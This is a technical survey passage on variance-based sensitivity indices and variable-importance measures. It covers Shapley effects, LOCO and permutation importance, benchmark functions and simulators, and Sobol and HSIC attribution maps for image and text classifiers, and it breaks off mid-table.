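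Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, found explicit building blocks for inputs that are 0 or 1. The building block for each set of inputs is, up to a constant, +1 if an even number of them equal 1 and −1 otherwise, divided by the probability of those inputs' values. Suppose two fair bits agree 80 per cent of the time. The function for the pair is then proportional to 1/0.4 = 2.5 where they agree and −1/0.1 = −10 where they differ. Dividing by the probability cancels the dependence, so given either value of the first bit, the function averages 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 10 = 0, as hierarchical orthogonality requires.

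The decomposition is unique if every combination of bits has a positive probability. Real data often don't meet this condition. If three bits encode whether a car is red, blue or green, exactly one of them equals 1, so most combinations are impossible. Ferrere and colleagues state that no canonical decomposition exists in such cases. They choose one by penalised regression, which favours simple explanations, and call the method a heuristic.

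*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the explicit form to inputs with any number of categories. The terms come from solving a system of linear equations, one for each combination of categories. An exact solution is practical up to about 10,000 combinations, but ten inputs with four categories each have more than a million. If only some combinations occur, the system shrinks to those. The analyst must then choose which building blocks to keep, and different choices can attribute the same output to different inputs.

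For continuous inputs, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) builds the terms from polynomials divided by the density of the inputs involved. It proves that every function with finite variance has a unique and stable expansion of this kind if the joint density on a box stays between two positive numbers. This condition excludes the empty regions that cause problems for marginal replacement. The density is usually unknown, and dividing by a poor estimate of a small density magnifies errors. The paper gives a simple estimator but does not establish how fast it converges.

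To turn the terms into variance shares, an analyst can give each one its covariance with the output. The shares then add up to 1, but some can be negative, as Il Idrissi and colleagues note. The three approaches give the following shares to x_1 and x_2:

| Model | Shapley effects | Proportional marginal effects | Generalised ANOVA shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1, ρ = 0.6 | 0.82, 0.18 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
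| x_1 + 2x_2, ρ = 0.6 | 0.37, 0.63 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| x_1 + 2x_2, ρ = −0.6 | 0.13, 0.87 | 0.20, 0.80 | −0.08, 1.08 |

The share of −0.08 reflects the fact that x_1 mostly offsets the variation that x_2 produces, but it cannot serve as a percentage of the variance. As ρ approaches 1, the Shapley effects in x_1 + 2x_2 approach one half each, while the proportional effects stay at 0.20 and 0.80. An analyst who believes that near-duplicates should rank equally will prefer the Shapley effects, and one who wants the ranking to reflect the coefficients will prefer the proportional effects.

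### What a score of zero should mean

Some statisticians have tried to settle such choices by setting requirements for any importance measure. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a single requirement, the minimal axiom. An input should score zero exactly when it is independent of the outcome given all the other inputs, meaning that it adds no information about the outcome beyond what they provide. If the model is Y = X_1, for example, then X_2 must score zero. Total indices satisfy the axiom, but first-order indices and Shapley effects violate it.

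Verdinelli and Wasserman address a different concern, which they call correlation distortion. They measure an input's importance by how much the best prediction worsens without it, which is called LOCO (for "leave out covariates"). For a deterministic model, this is the total index before division by the output variance. In a linear model, it equals the squared coefficient times the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. An input with a large coefficient can therefore have a tiny score if the other inputs predict it well, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the outcome hardly depends on it.

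They propose three axioms to prevent this. First, an input should score zero exactly when the expected outcome is not a function of it. Second, in a linear model, an input's score should be its squared coefficient. Third, under the correlation-free axiom, the score may depend on how the outcome responds to the inputs, on the input's own distribution and on the joint distribution of the other inputs, but not on how the input relates to the others.

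One measure that satisfies all three is decorrelated LOCO, which is the LOCO score that the input would have if it kept its own distribution but became independent of the rest, divided by its variance. For Y = X_1, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | X_1, X_2 at ρ = 0.6 | X_1, X_2 at ρ = 0.99 | Minimal axiom | Correlation-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1, 0.36 | 1, 0.98 | no | no |
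| Shapley effect | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.51, 0.49 | no | no |
| Total index | 0.64, 0 | 0.02, 0 | yes | no |
| Decorrelated LOCO | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes | yes |

The minimal and correlation-free axioms are compatible as long as no input is an exact function of the others. They usually agree on which inputs score zero, because if the outcome is a function of the inputs plus independent noise, an input adds no information exactly when the function does not depend on it. They differ on how large the other scores should be. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of predicting house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Someone who wants to know what each input contributes uniquely should discount both, because they carry largely the same information. The minimal axiom permits this discount but does not require it, while the correlation-free axiom forbids it.

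The two approaches contradict each other when inputs are perfectly correlated. If X_1 and X_2 are identical, neither adds anything to the other, so the minimal axiom requires both to score zero. A correlation-free score for X_1 should still equal its squared coefficient, but no data can determine that coefficient. An earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), accepts this consequence, arguing that it should be impossible to estimate the importance of one input among perfectly correlated ones and that an infinitely wide confidence interval is the appropriate answer. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude perfect correlation by assumption.

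The definitions of zero also differ when an input affects only the spread of the outcome. Suppose the outcome is normal with mean X_1 and variance X_2, and the two inputs are independent. X_2 does not affect the expected outcome, so Verdinelli and Wasserman's first axiom gives it a score of zero. But X_2 carries information about the outcome's spread, so the minimal axiom requires a positive score.

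In practice, removing the effect of correlation brings back the problem of empty regions. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this a Faustian bargain. A correlation-free score depends on the expected outcome at combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur, where any estimate is mostly extrapolation. In one of their simulations, the outcome was five times an input W plus noise, and another input was close to 3W². Most combinations of the two were nearly impossible, and the estimate of decorrelated LOCO was much too small. A statistical correction for the bias exists in principle, but it requires estimates of the input density and works worst under strong correlation, when it is most needed.

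Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore recommend, as a compromise, dividing the ordinary LOCO score by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. In a linear model, this recovers the squared coefficient. For Y = X_1², it overcorrects, and the score rises from 2 for independent inputs to 2.72 at ρ = 0.6, although the function has not changed.

The minimal axiom has a practical advantage because statisticians have many tests of conditional independence with known error rates, whereas Reyero Lobo and colleagues know of no procedure designed to test whether an expected outcome is a function of a given input. They also show that permutation importance satisfies the minimal axiom in theory, even though it draws replacement values from the input's marginal distribution. The best possible predictor does not depend on an input that adds no information, so shuffling that input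 leaves the predictions unchanged, even when it creates impossible combinations of inputs. Hooker and Mentch's forest shows what can go wrong when the predictor is not the best possible one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use simulations to examine how closely fitted models approach this ideal.

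## Experiments in which the correct ranking is known

To test an importance measure, researchers choose a function or simulator whose sensitivity indices they can compute, either by algebra or by running it many thousands of times, and check whether the measure's scores recover those indices. A measure can fail this test because its scores were poorly estimated or because it measures something other than the chosen index.

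### The Ishigami function

Ishigami and Homma published the best-known test function in 1990:

f = sin x_1 + 7 sin² x_2 + 0.1 x_3⁴ sin x_1

The three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π. x_3 has no effect of its own and only changes the height of the sine wave in x_1. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, a 2019 paper, gives the variances in closed form. They are 4.346 for the x_1 term, 6.125 for the x_2 term and 3.374 for the interaction of x_1 and x_3, for a total of 13.845. Every measure in the table below can be derived algebraically from the formula.

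| Measure | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 | x_2, x_1, x_3 |
| Total index | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 | x_1, x_2, x_3 |
| ν_i | 7.7 | 24.5 | 11.0 | x_2, x_3, x_1 |
| Shapley effect, as a share of variance | 0.436 | 0.442 | 0.122 | x_2, x_1, x_3 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.88 | 2.23 | 0.66 | x_2, x_1, x_3 |

The first-order index, the total index and the derivative-based measure ν_i each rank the inputs in a different order, and all three rankings are correct. If only one input can be measured, measuring x_2 reduces the variance most, by 44 per cent on average. If all but one can be measured, the most variance remains when x_1 is left out. An analyst who used first-order indices to simplify the model would fix x_3 at a constant, which would change the output substantially because x_3 is involved in 24 per cent of the variance.

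The order given by ν_i reflects how fast each term oscillates. For a sine wave that completes one cycle over this range, the average squared slope equals the variance, so ν_1 is exactly the variance that involves x_1. The wave in x_2 completes two cycles, so its average squared slope is four times its variance. The fourth power of x_3 is nearly flat in the middle of the range and steep at the ends, and its average squared slope is 3.3 times its variance. The upper bounds on the total indices are 2.2, 7.1 and 3.2, which are all uninformative because a total index cannot exceed 1.

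The first-order and total indices disagree because the coefficient 7 lies between 5.9 and 7.9. Below that range, x_1 would lead on both indices, and above it, x_2 would. The known answer also depends on the input distribution. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) tests a variant of the function whose inputs follow a mixture of normal distributions, with x_1 and x_2 correlated. The classical indices then add up to more than 1.

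The function is also useful for checking software. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) uses two packages to estimate the function's indices from samples. In one run, the estimated first-order indices add up to 0.768, while the exact sum is 0.756. Goda used the function to compare two estimators of Shapley effects with the exact values.

### Three hydrological simulators

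Most simulators have no closed-form indices, but if one runs fast enough, an analyst can estimate its indices accurately and treat the estimates as correct. *Tree based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis* uses both kinds of test, with the Ishigami function, whose indices have a closed form, and models of an H1N1 influenza pandemic and of climate and the economy. Scores from Extra-Trees, a relative of the random forest, closely approximated the relative sizes of the total indices and compared favourably with the Morris method.

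Yeste and colleagues ran a larger test with three hydrological simulators, HBV (13 uncertain parameters), HyMod (5) and VIC (9), each applied to three river catchments in northern Germany. The output was the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which scores how well the simulated daily streamflow matches measurements over 19 years, where 1 means a perfect match. With 10,000 sample points, estimating the total indices for each catchment took 150,000 runs of HBV, 70,000 of HyMod and 110,000 of VIC.

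They then trained three kinds of surrogate, or fast substitute for the simulator, on only 10,000 of those runs. These were a random forest of 100 trees, a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, and a linear regression. For the catchment that they report in most detail, the surrogates accounted for the following shares of the output variance:

| Surrogate | HBV | HyMod | VIC |
|---|---|---|---|
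| Random forest | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| Neural network | 0.987 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Linear regression | 0.263 | 0.739 | 0.788 |

Theory predicts that permutation importance is twice the total index times the output variance. The random forests and neural networks followed this relationship closely on all three simulators, and reproduced the order and relative sizes of the total indices with minor discrepancies. The linear surrogate failed on HBV, where it misjudged the relative importance of the dominant parameters. On VIC it got the relative sizes about right, but the values departed from the relationship. It followed the relationship well only on HyMod, although it fit HyMod slightly worse than VIC. A surrogate's overall fit is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of its importance scores.

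In these three simulators, mean absolute SHAP values rose with the total index and ranked the parameters in nearly the same order, but with more scatter than permutation importance. This agreement does not hold for every function. For the Ishigami function, the mean absolute SHAP value ranks x_2 first, while the total index ranks x_1 first.

Yeste and colleagues measured the fit on the same points they used for training and deliberately accepted overfitting. The high fit of the forests and networks is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate at other points. The match with the total indices is stronger evidence, because shuffling creates parameter combinations absent from the training data, while the total indices come from the simulator itself. Five versions of each forest and network, with different sizes or random seeds, also gave nearly identical scores.

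The experiment depends on independent inputs, so Yeste and colleagues drew each parameter separately from a uniform distribution between a lower and an upper bound. They could not do this directly for the thicknesses of VIC's first two soil layers, because the second layer must be thicker than the first. Instead, they sampled the first layer's thickness and the difference between the two. This keeps the inputs independent, but one score now measures the effect of the difference in thickness, and the first layer's score includes the effect of thickening both layers together.

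An average over all parameter values can also hide what happens in the region a modeller cares about. On HBV, the efficiency score ranged from close to 1 down to about −6, so much of the variance reflects how badly the poor parameter sets perform. Yeste and colleagues examined SHAP values for individual runs to see what this average hides. In HyMod, the best runs had positive SHAP values for the most influential parameter, which sets the share of water that flows off quickly. Two other parameters had similar average importance but very different patterns of individual SHAP values.

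### Estimating indices from existing data

Yeste and colleagues could choose the inputs at which to run their simulators, but an analyst with a medical registry or a survey has only the observations that someone else collected. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, estimates first-order indices from such data by fitting a model to part of it. The analyst sets one input to a chosen value in every remaining row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for a grid of values. The variance of these averages, divided by the variance of the model's ordinary predictions, estimates the first-order index. For x_3 in the Ishigami function, an accurate model would give the same average at every grid value, because sin x_1 averages to zero, so the estimated index would correctly be zero.

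Dividing by the variance of the predictions rather than the outcomes keeps random noise in the outcomes from lowering the index. Vannucci proves that the estimate converges to the true index as the amount of data grows, if the fitted model converges to the true function and the inputs are independent. Experimenters can choose inputs that are independent, but inputs measured in a survey rarely are. With correlated inputs, the procedure would average predictions over combinations of inputs that may never occur.

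### Tests with correlated and unused inputs

Reyero Lobo and colleagues built simulations in which the inputs are correlated and some do not affect the outcome. The simplest has two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that is a multiple of the first. They fitted a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, to 10,000 samples and repeated this 100 times. They computed SAGE, which uses Shapley's rule to divide a model's predictive performance among its inputs. The unused input received a positive score, as theory predicts, because its exact Shapley effect is 18 per cent of the outcome's variance.

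A larger simulation has ten normal inputs, numbered from 0 to 9. Neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.6, inputs two places apart have a correlation of 0.36, and so on. The outcome is

Y = x_0 + 2x_1 − x_4² + x_7x_8

and the other five inputs are unused. Reyero Lobo and colleagues drew 5,000 samples, repeated the experiment at least 50 times and compared a dozen methods. Three of them gave the unused inputs clearly positive scores:

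- SAGE with conditional replacement
- the predictive value that SAGE assigns to each input alone
- leave-one-covariate-in, which trains a model on a single input and measures how well it predicts

The unused inputs received scores near zero from permutation importance, conditional permutation, SAGE with marginal replacement, and LOCO, which retrains the model without the input. The minimal axiom predicts this division. It also appeared with random forests, support vector regression and neural networks, and remained stable across sample sizes from 100 to 5,000.

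The exact values, calculated from the formula and the correlations, show why the methods disagree. Permutation importance is divided in the table by twice the output variance to make it comparable with the indices.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_0 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| x_1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| x_4 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| x_7 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
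| x_8 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| x_2 (unused) | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The first-order index ranks the unused input x_2 above x_4, x_7 and x_8, all of which the function uses. Because x_2 is a good predictor of its neighbour x_1, measuring x_2 would remove 23 per cent of the output variance, so its high rank is not an estimation error. The total index and permutation importance both give x_2 a score of zero, but they rank the used inputs differently. Among these, x_0 is third on the total index and last on permutation importance. A method can therefore score unused inputs correctly without ranking the others in the order a user needs.

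Permutation importance recovers these zeros only if the fitted model does not depend on the unused inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested this in eight settings, with up to 100 inputs and correlations of up to 0.9, using learning methods that ranged from linear regression to large ensembles. The unused inputs generally received negligible scores. In some highly correlated settings, they received small positive scores with neural networks and nearest-neighbour models, but still scored far below the inputs that mattered.

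These results are compatible with those of Hooker and Mentch, who found distorted rankings of relevant inputs at a correlation of 0.9, because Reyero Lobo and colleagues mainly tested whether irrelevant inputs score close to zero.

Near-duplicate inputs are a harder case. Reyero Lobo and colleagues discuss an example by Ewald and co-workers, in which two irrelevant inputs are almost identical and the fitted linear model includes the term 0.36x_1 − 0.36x_2. The two parts nearly cancel for every real case, so the term hardly affects the predictions. Shuffling either input breaks the cancellation, which makes both inputs appear to matter. If both have a variance of 1, the mean squared change in the prediction is about 0.26. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute this to poor estimation of the model, not to permutation importance itself, but someone who has only the fitted model still gets the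 misleading scores. Their simulations left out near-duplicates.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also tested the methods on real data about bicycle rentals. The methods that satisfy the minimal axiom gave the year a score of about zero, but nobody knows whether that is correct. The researchers therefore added an artificial input whose correct score was known to be zero. It had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real inputs but no further connection to rentals. Permutation importance gave it a score of zero. LOCO should also give zero in theory, but its scores varied widely and were often not zero, because each retrained model differs slightly from the original.

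More accurate models did not always give steadier importance scores. In the ten-input simulation, gradient boosting predicted better than a random forest, but its scores varied more from one repetition to the next.

### Global activity scores and noisy functions

Some simulators return slightly different outputs when they run twice on the same inputs, which makes derivatives hard to estimate. The global activity scores of Yue and Ökten replace each derivative with the slope between two randomly drawn values of an input. If z is a random point and v_i is a fresh draw of input i, the slope is

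D_i = [f(z with z_i replaced by v_i) − f(z)] / (v_i − z_i)

The rest of the calculation is the same as for activity scores. With all directions included, the score γ_i is the average of D_i². For inputs uniform on (0, 1), the total index is at most γ_i / (2 Var(Y)). For quadratic functions of independent standard normal inputs, the total index equals γ_i / Var(Y).

Yue and Ökten tested the scores on a function of ten inputs, each uniform between −0.5 and 0.5:

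f = z_1 + 2z_2 + … + 10z_10 + 10(z_1z_2 − z_9z_10) + kε

Here ε is standard normal noise and k sets its size. They compared the scores with total indices, activity scores and ν_i. They estimated derivatives by changing an input by 0.001 and dividing the change in output by 0.001.

| Noise level k | ν_i and activity scores | Global activity scores, all directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ν_i gives the same order as the total index | same order as the total index |
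| 0.01 | ν_i keeps most of the order but distorts relative sizes; activity scores misrank several inputs | almost indistinguishable from the total index |
| 0.1 | fail to identify the important inputs | same order, except for inputs 1 and 6 |
| 1 | fail to identify the important inputs | overrate the least important inputs |

The small step explains the failures. The difference between two noisy outputs has a noise variance of 2k², so dividing the difference by the step of 0.001 and squaring the result adds 2,000,000k² to every ν_i on average. The true values range from 9 to 108. At k = 0.01, the noise adds an average of 200 to each value, which makes the least important input appear about two-thirds as important as the most important one. At k = 0.1, it adds an average of 20,000, and random errors in that amount obscure the real differences between inputs.

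Global activity scores are more robust to noise because two random draws are usually far apart, so dividing by the distance between them amplifies the noise much less. Some pairs are still close together, which helps explain why the scores deteriorate at k = 1. Yue and Ökten tried the Morris method with absolute effects, an older method that also takes larger steps, and found it at least as robust as their own scores on this function.

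Even without noise, a strongly nonlinear function can separate the measures. Sobol' and Kucherenko devised an example with four inputs, each uniform on (0, 1). Its output is the sum of the inputs, each measured from 1/2, plus the interaction 50(x_1 − 1/2)(x_2 − 1/2)⁵. The exact scores are:

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 and x_4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.237 |
| ν_i | 1.22 | 3.26 | 1 |
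| γ_i | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1 |

The fifth power is steep near the ends of the range, which inflates ν_2. Global activity scores reduce this distortion because they average the slope over longer distances. They still rank x_2 above x_1, although the two have the same total index.

The third test used a standard model of a 14-node electrical network, with the voltage at one node as the output. Node 4 had the second-largest total index, 0.22, but its share of the summed ν_i was almost zero. This does not contradict the upper bound, because a share can be very small when the derivatives for other nodes are much larger. The six nodes with the highest global activity scores were also the six with the highest total indices, in a slightly different order.

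Backpropagation computes a neural network's gradients without taking small steps, so this kind of noise does not affect them, but fine ripples in the output still can.

### Networks whose inputs are pixels or words

The known answers in these tests come from an input distribution that the researcher can write down and sample. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that simulator parameters are usually treated as independent, each varying within a fixed range. Drawing every pixel of an image independently from a uniform distribution would produce static. An analyst could compute total indices for a classifier on static, but would learn little from them about how it classifies photographs.

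Sampling realistic images requires a model of how pixels depend on one another. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) calls building a statistical model of the input data a separate challenging task. Even with a perfect model of photographs, most total indices would be close to zero, because neighbouring pixels predict one another so well. The pixels of an object could all score near zero even if the object as a whole determined the label.

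The inputs of a simulator, such as soil depth, also keep their meaning from one run to the next. In contrast, the same pixel may show an ear in one photograph and sky in another, and the fifth word of a sentence can be almost anything. An average ranking of pixel or word positions is therefore rarely useful, and people usually want scores for a particular image or sentence. The experiments above mostly compare averages over many cases, so a method could pass them and still assign credit wrongly in individual cases.

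Words raise a further difficulty because there is no natural distance between "bank" and "river" to divide a change in output by. Networks convert words into lists of numbers, and gradients can be computed with respect to those numbers, but most points between the lists for two words do not correspond to any word.

A method that fails on a known function may also fail on larger networks if the cause of the failure is present there too. Steep ripples, for example, can mislead a derivative-based measure whether a function has two inputs or 150,528, the number in a small colour photograph. Successes are harder to generalize. Permutation importance matched the total indices of the hydrological simulators because the parameters were independent and the surrogates were accurate on shuffled inputs. Neither condition holds when the shuffled inputs are pixels.

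When the correct ranking is unknown, researchers sometimes check whether different methods agree. *Physics-based prediction, uncertainty quantification and decision-making for IN718 crystallographic texture intensity* (2026), a study of 3D-printed metal, compares SHAP values with first-order and total indices for four process settings. Both calculations draw the settings independently from the same uniform ranges, which differ from the settings used in the experiments. The paper therefore treats agreement between them as a sign of consistency under a shared distribution, not as independent validation.

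## Experiments on image and text classifiers

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) calculated total indices for image classifiers in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They used the settings of a mask that hides parts of one image as inputs, because these settings can be chosen independently even though the image's pixels depend on one another.

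### The Sobol attribution method

The method treats the network as a black box and uses only its score for one class. It has six steps:

1. Divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid and give each of the 121 cells a mask value between 0 and 1.
2. Draw two sets of 32 masks from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than ordinary random draws.
3. For each cell, combine the two sets into a hybrid set, as in the earlier estimator. With the two original sets, this makes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 masks.
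4. Apply each mask to the image. A mask value of m turns a pixel x into mx + (1 − m)μ, where μ is a fixed baseline such as black. A value of 1 leaves the cell unchanged, and a value of 0 replaces it completely.
5. Run the network on all 3,936 altered images and estimate each cell's total index with Jansen's formula.
6. Interpolate between the 121 indices to make a heat map the size of the image.

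Because the mask values are independent, the variance of the score splits exactly into contributions from individual cells and their interactions, even when neighbouring pixels are similar. But the analysis is global only over masks of one image. If a cell over a dog's ear has a total index of 0.1, fading that cell is involved in 10 per cent of the variance in the "dog" score across faded versions of this photograph. The index does not describe how the network uses ears in other photographs, and each new photograph requires another 3,936 runs.

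Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, instead varied the real inputs of a small network that predicts diabetes from eight clinical measurements. With 65,536 sample points, they found that glucose, body mass index and age mattered most. A network retrained on these three and insulin classified about 80 per cent of 200 test patients correctly, compared with 82.5 per cent for the original network and 69 per cent for one trained on the other four measurements. They call the same analysis practically impossible for large image networks. Masks make it possible by limiting the analysis to one image at a time.

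Fading many cells at once can reveal redundancy that occlusion misses. Suppose a "face" score is 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either eye alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives both eyes an importance of zero. If random masks hide each eye independently half the time, each eye has a total index of 2/3.

A total index cannot be negative, so a patch that counts against the class can have as high an index as one that supports it. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested a signed version, which gives each total index a plus sign if hiding that patch alone lowers the class score and a minus sign if hiding it raises the score.

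### Deletion, insertion and the pointing game

Nobody knows the correct ranking of the patches in a photograph, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. The deletion test replaces pixels with a baseline value, starting with those the method ranks highest, and measures the area under the curve of the class score. A smaller area is better because it means the score fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

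Fel and colleagues ran both tests on four image classifiers, using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The methods they compared included RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to masks that leave the class score high.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50V2 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, EfficientNet | Deletion, MobileNetV2 | Insertion, ResNet50V2 |
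|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.370 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.264 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.546 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.445 |
| Gradient times input | 0.140 | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.194 |
| Saliency map | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.363 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.233 |
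| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 | 0.154 |

The Sobol method had the best deletion score on ResNet50V2, but it was only 0.002 better than Integrated Gradients, which did better on the other three networks. The Sobol method scored better than RISE, the main competing black-box method, on all four. The first-order Sobol indices (0.170 on ResNet50V2) scored worse than the total indices on every network, which suggests that interactions between patches matter.

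Occlusion did worse than a random order on every network. This is puzzling, because occlusion ranks patches by how much the score falls when they are covered, which is close to what the deletion test measures. Fel and colleagues do not explain the result, so it is weak evidence against occlusion in general.

RISE is far ahead on the insertion test. Fel and colleagues prefer the deletion test because its decisive early steps use images close to the original, while the early steps of insertion use almost blank images. The argument is reasonable, but their method also does better on deletion.

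The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn by people around the object. With ResNet50 on Pascal VOC photographs, the Sobol method succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time, RISE 86.4 per cent and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients and activations from a late layer, 90.4 per cent. Always pointing to the centre succeeded 69.6 per cent of the time. On COCO, whose photographs often contain several objects, the Sobol method and Grad-CAM both scored 57.3 per cent and the centre 27.8 per cent.

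The pointing game measures agreement with people and assumes the network uses the same regions they do. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an accurate map should highlight the snow, but the test would count that as a failure. The test also cannot assess explanations of wrong predictions, which are often the ones users most need.

Fel and colleagues also measured how quickly each method's ranking settled. On 500 photographs, they compared each method's map after fewer network runs with its map after 10,000, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders. After 1,000 runs, the correlation was 0.8 for the Sobol method and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000 runs, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.73. This test measures stability rather than accuracy, since a method can settle quickly on a wrong ranking. RISE's correlation of 0.73 after 7,000 runs suggests that the RISE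 map used for comparison had not settled.

The Sobol method's deletion score on ResNet50V2 improved from 0.151 with 492 runs to 0.121 with 2,460, and the standard 3,936 runs brought no further gain. Computing a map took about 6 seconds, compared with 13 for RISE and 0.015 for Grad-CAM.

### How many words a mask removes

For text, Fel and colleagues used film reviews and two classifiers that label them as positive or negative. One was BERT, a pretrained language model, and the other was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence. Because a word cannot be partly faded, they kept it if its mask value exceeded 0.5 and removed it otherwise, so each mask removed about half of the words. In the test, they deleted up to 20 words from each of 1,000 sentences, starting with the highest-ranked.

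| Method | Word deletion, BERT | Word deletion, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.531 | 0.440 |
| Sobol, signed | 0.598 | 0.461 |
| Sobol, unsigned | 0.662 | 0.523 |
| Best gradient method | 0.682 | 0.529 |

Occlusion came last on images but was clearly the best method on both text classifiers. Part of the gap arises because sensitivity indices are unsigned. In a positive review, the word "boring" may strongly affect the classifier's score, so an index can rank it near the top. But deleting it makes the review look more positive, which worsens the deletion score.

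Most of the remaining gap comes from the masks. Fel and colleagues argue that removing half of a review often removes the very words that support the decision. They repeated the BERT experiment with the signed method and masks that kept more of the text:

| Share of words kept | Word deletion, signed Sobol |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.598 |
| 90% | 0.553 |
| 95% | 0.527 |

All three rows used the same classifier and index. Changing only the mask distribution brought the method from well behind occlusion to level with it, so the original result was not evidence that total indices work badly on text.

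The formula for the total index shows why the scores converge. If a mask keeps each word independently with probability p, then

T_i = p(1 − p) E[Δ_i²] / Var(Y)

where Δ_i is the change in the score when word i disappears, and the average runs over random states of the other words. As p approaches 1, the other words are nearly always present, and Δ_i approaches the occlusion score. Squaring it removes the sign, which the signed version restores, so the signed ranking approaches the occlusion ranking. The score of 0.527 therefore does not show that the Sobol method is better than occlusion. With masks this light, the two methods measure nearly the same thing.

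The mask distribution can reverse a ranking even in a very simple model. Suppose the word "dull" adds 0.6 to a negative-sentiment score, and the phrase "waste of time" adds 1 if all three of its words are present. If masks keep each word independently with probability p, E[Δ_i²] is 0.36 for "dull" and p² for each word of the phrase. "Dull" therefore ranks first when p is 0.5 (p² = 0.25), but the words of the phrase rank first when p is 0.95 (p² ≈ 0.90).

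There is no natural distribution of masks, so the analyst has to choose one that suits the question. Masks that remove few words suit questions about small edits to a particular sentence, while masks that remove many words show which ones still affect the classifier when much of the context is gone. Fel and colleagues expect total indices to do better on language tasks where words interact more than they do in film reviews, but they did not test this.

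### Replacing variance with a measure of dependence

Variance measures only how widely an output is spread, so two very different distributions can have the same variance. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) therefore proposes scoring each patch by how strongly the whole distribution of outputs depends on whether the patch is visible. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which, with suitable kernels, is zero only if two quantities are independent. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are.

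The method lays a 7 by 7 grid over the image and draws n random masks, each of which hides about half of the 49 patches. For one patch, the table K records which masks agree, with K_ab = 1 if masks a and b both show the patch or both hide it, and 0 otherwise. A second table, L, records how similar the network's outputs are for each pair of masks, on a scale that falls from 1 towards 0 as the outputs move apart. The estimate is

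HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where multiplying by H subtracts averages from the table, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The score is high if masks that treat the patch alike also tend to produce similar outputs.

First-order variance indices can miss a patch's effect on the output. Suppose the output is always 0.5 when a patch is visible, but 0 or 1 with equal probability when it is hidden, depending on a second patch. The mean output is 0.5 either way, so the first patch has a first-order index of zero, while its HSIC is positive. But the first patch's total index is 0.5, so the case for replacing variance-based indices with HSIC is much stronger for first-order indices than for total indices.

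HSIC for a single patch is closer to a first-order index. If L contained the product of each pair of outputs instead of their similarity, HSIC would equal half of V_i, the variance that the patch explains alone. Like V_i, HSIC can miss inputs that matter only together, such as the two coins in the earlier example.

Novello and colleagues score the interaction between two patches by taking the HSIC of the pair and subtracting the HSIC of each patch. They prove that a particular kernel makes this subtraction valid for masks that hide each patch half the time. In a photograph of a puma, the pair of patches over the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single patch, over the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They selected this photograph as an illustration, and many others showed no significant interactions.

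HSIC's clearest advantage is speed. One set of masks serves every patch, whereas the Sobol method needs an extra set for each cell. Novello and colleagues used either 764 or 1,536 masks per image, and compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They added a third test, μFidelity, which hides random fifths of the image and correlates the drop in the class score with the total importance of the hidden pixels. The results for ResNet50 were:

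| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.187 | 1.7 |
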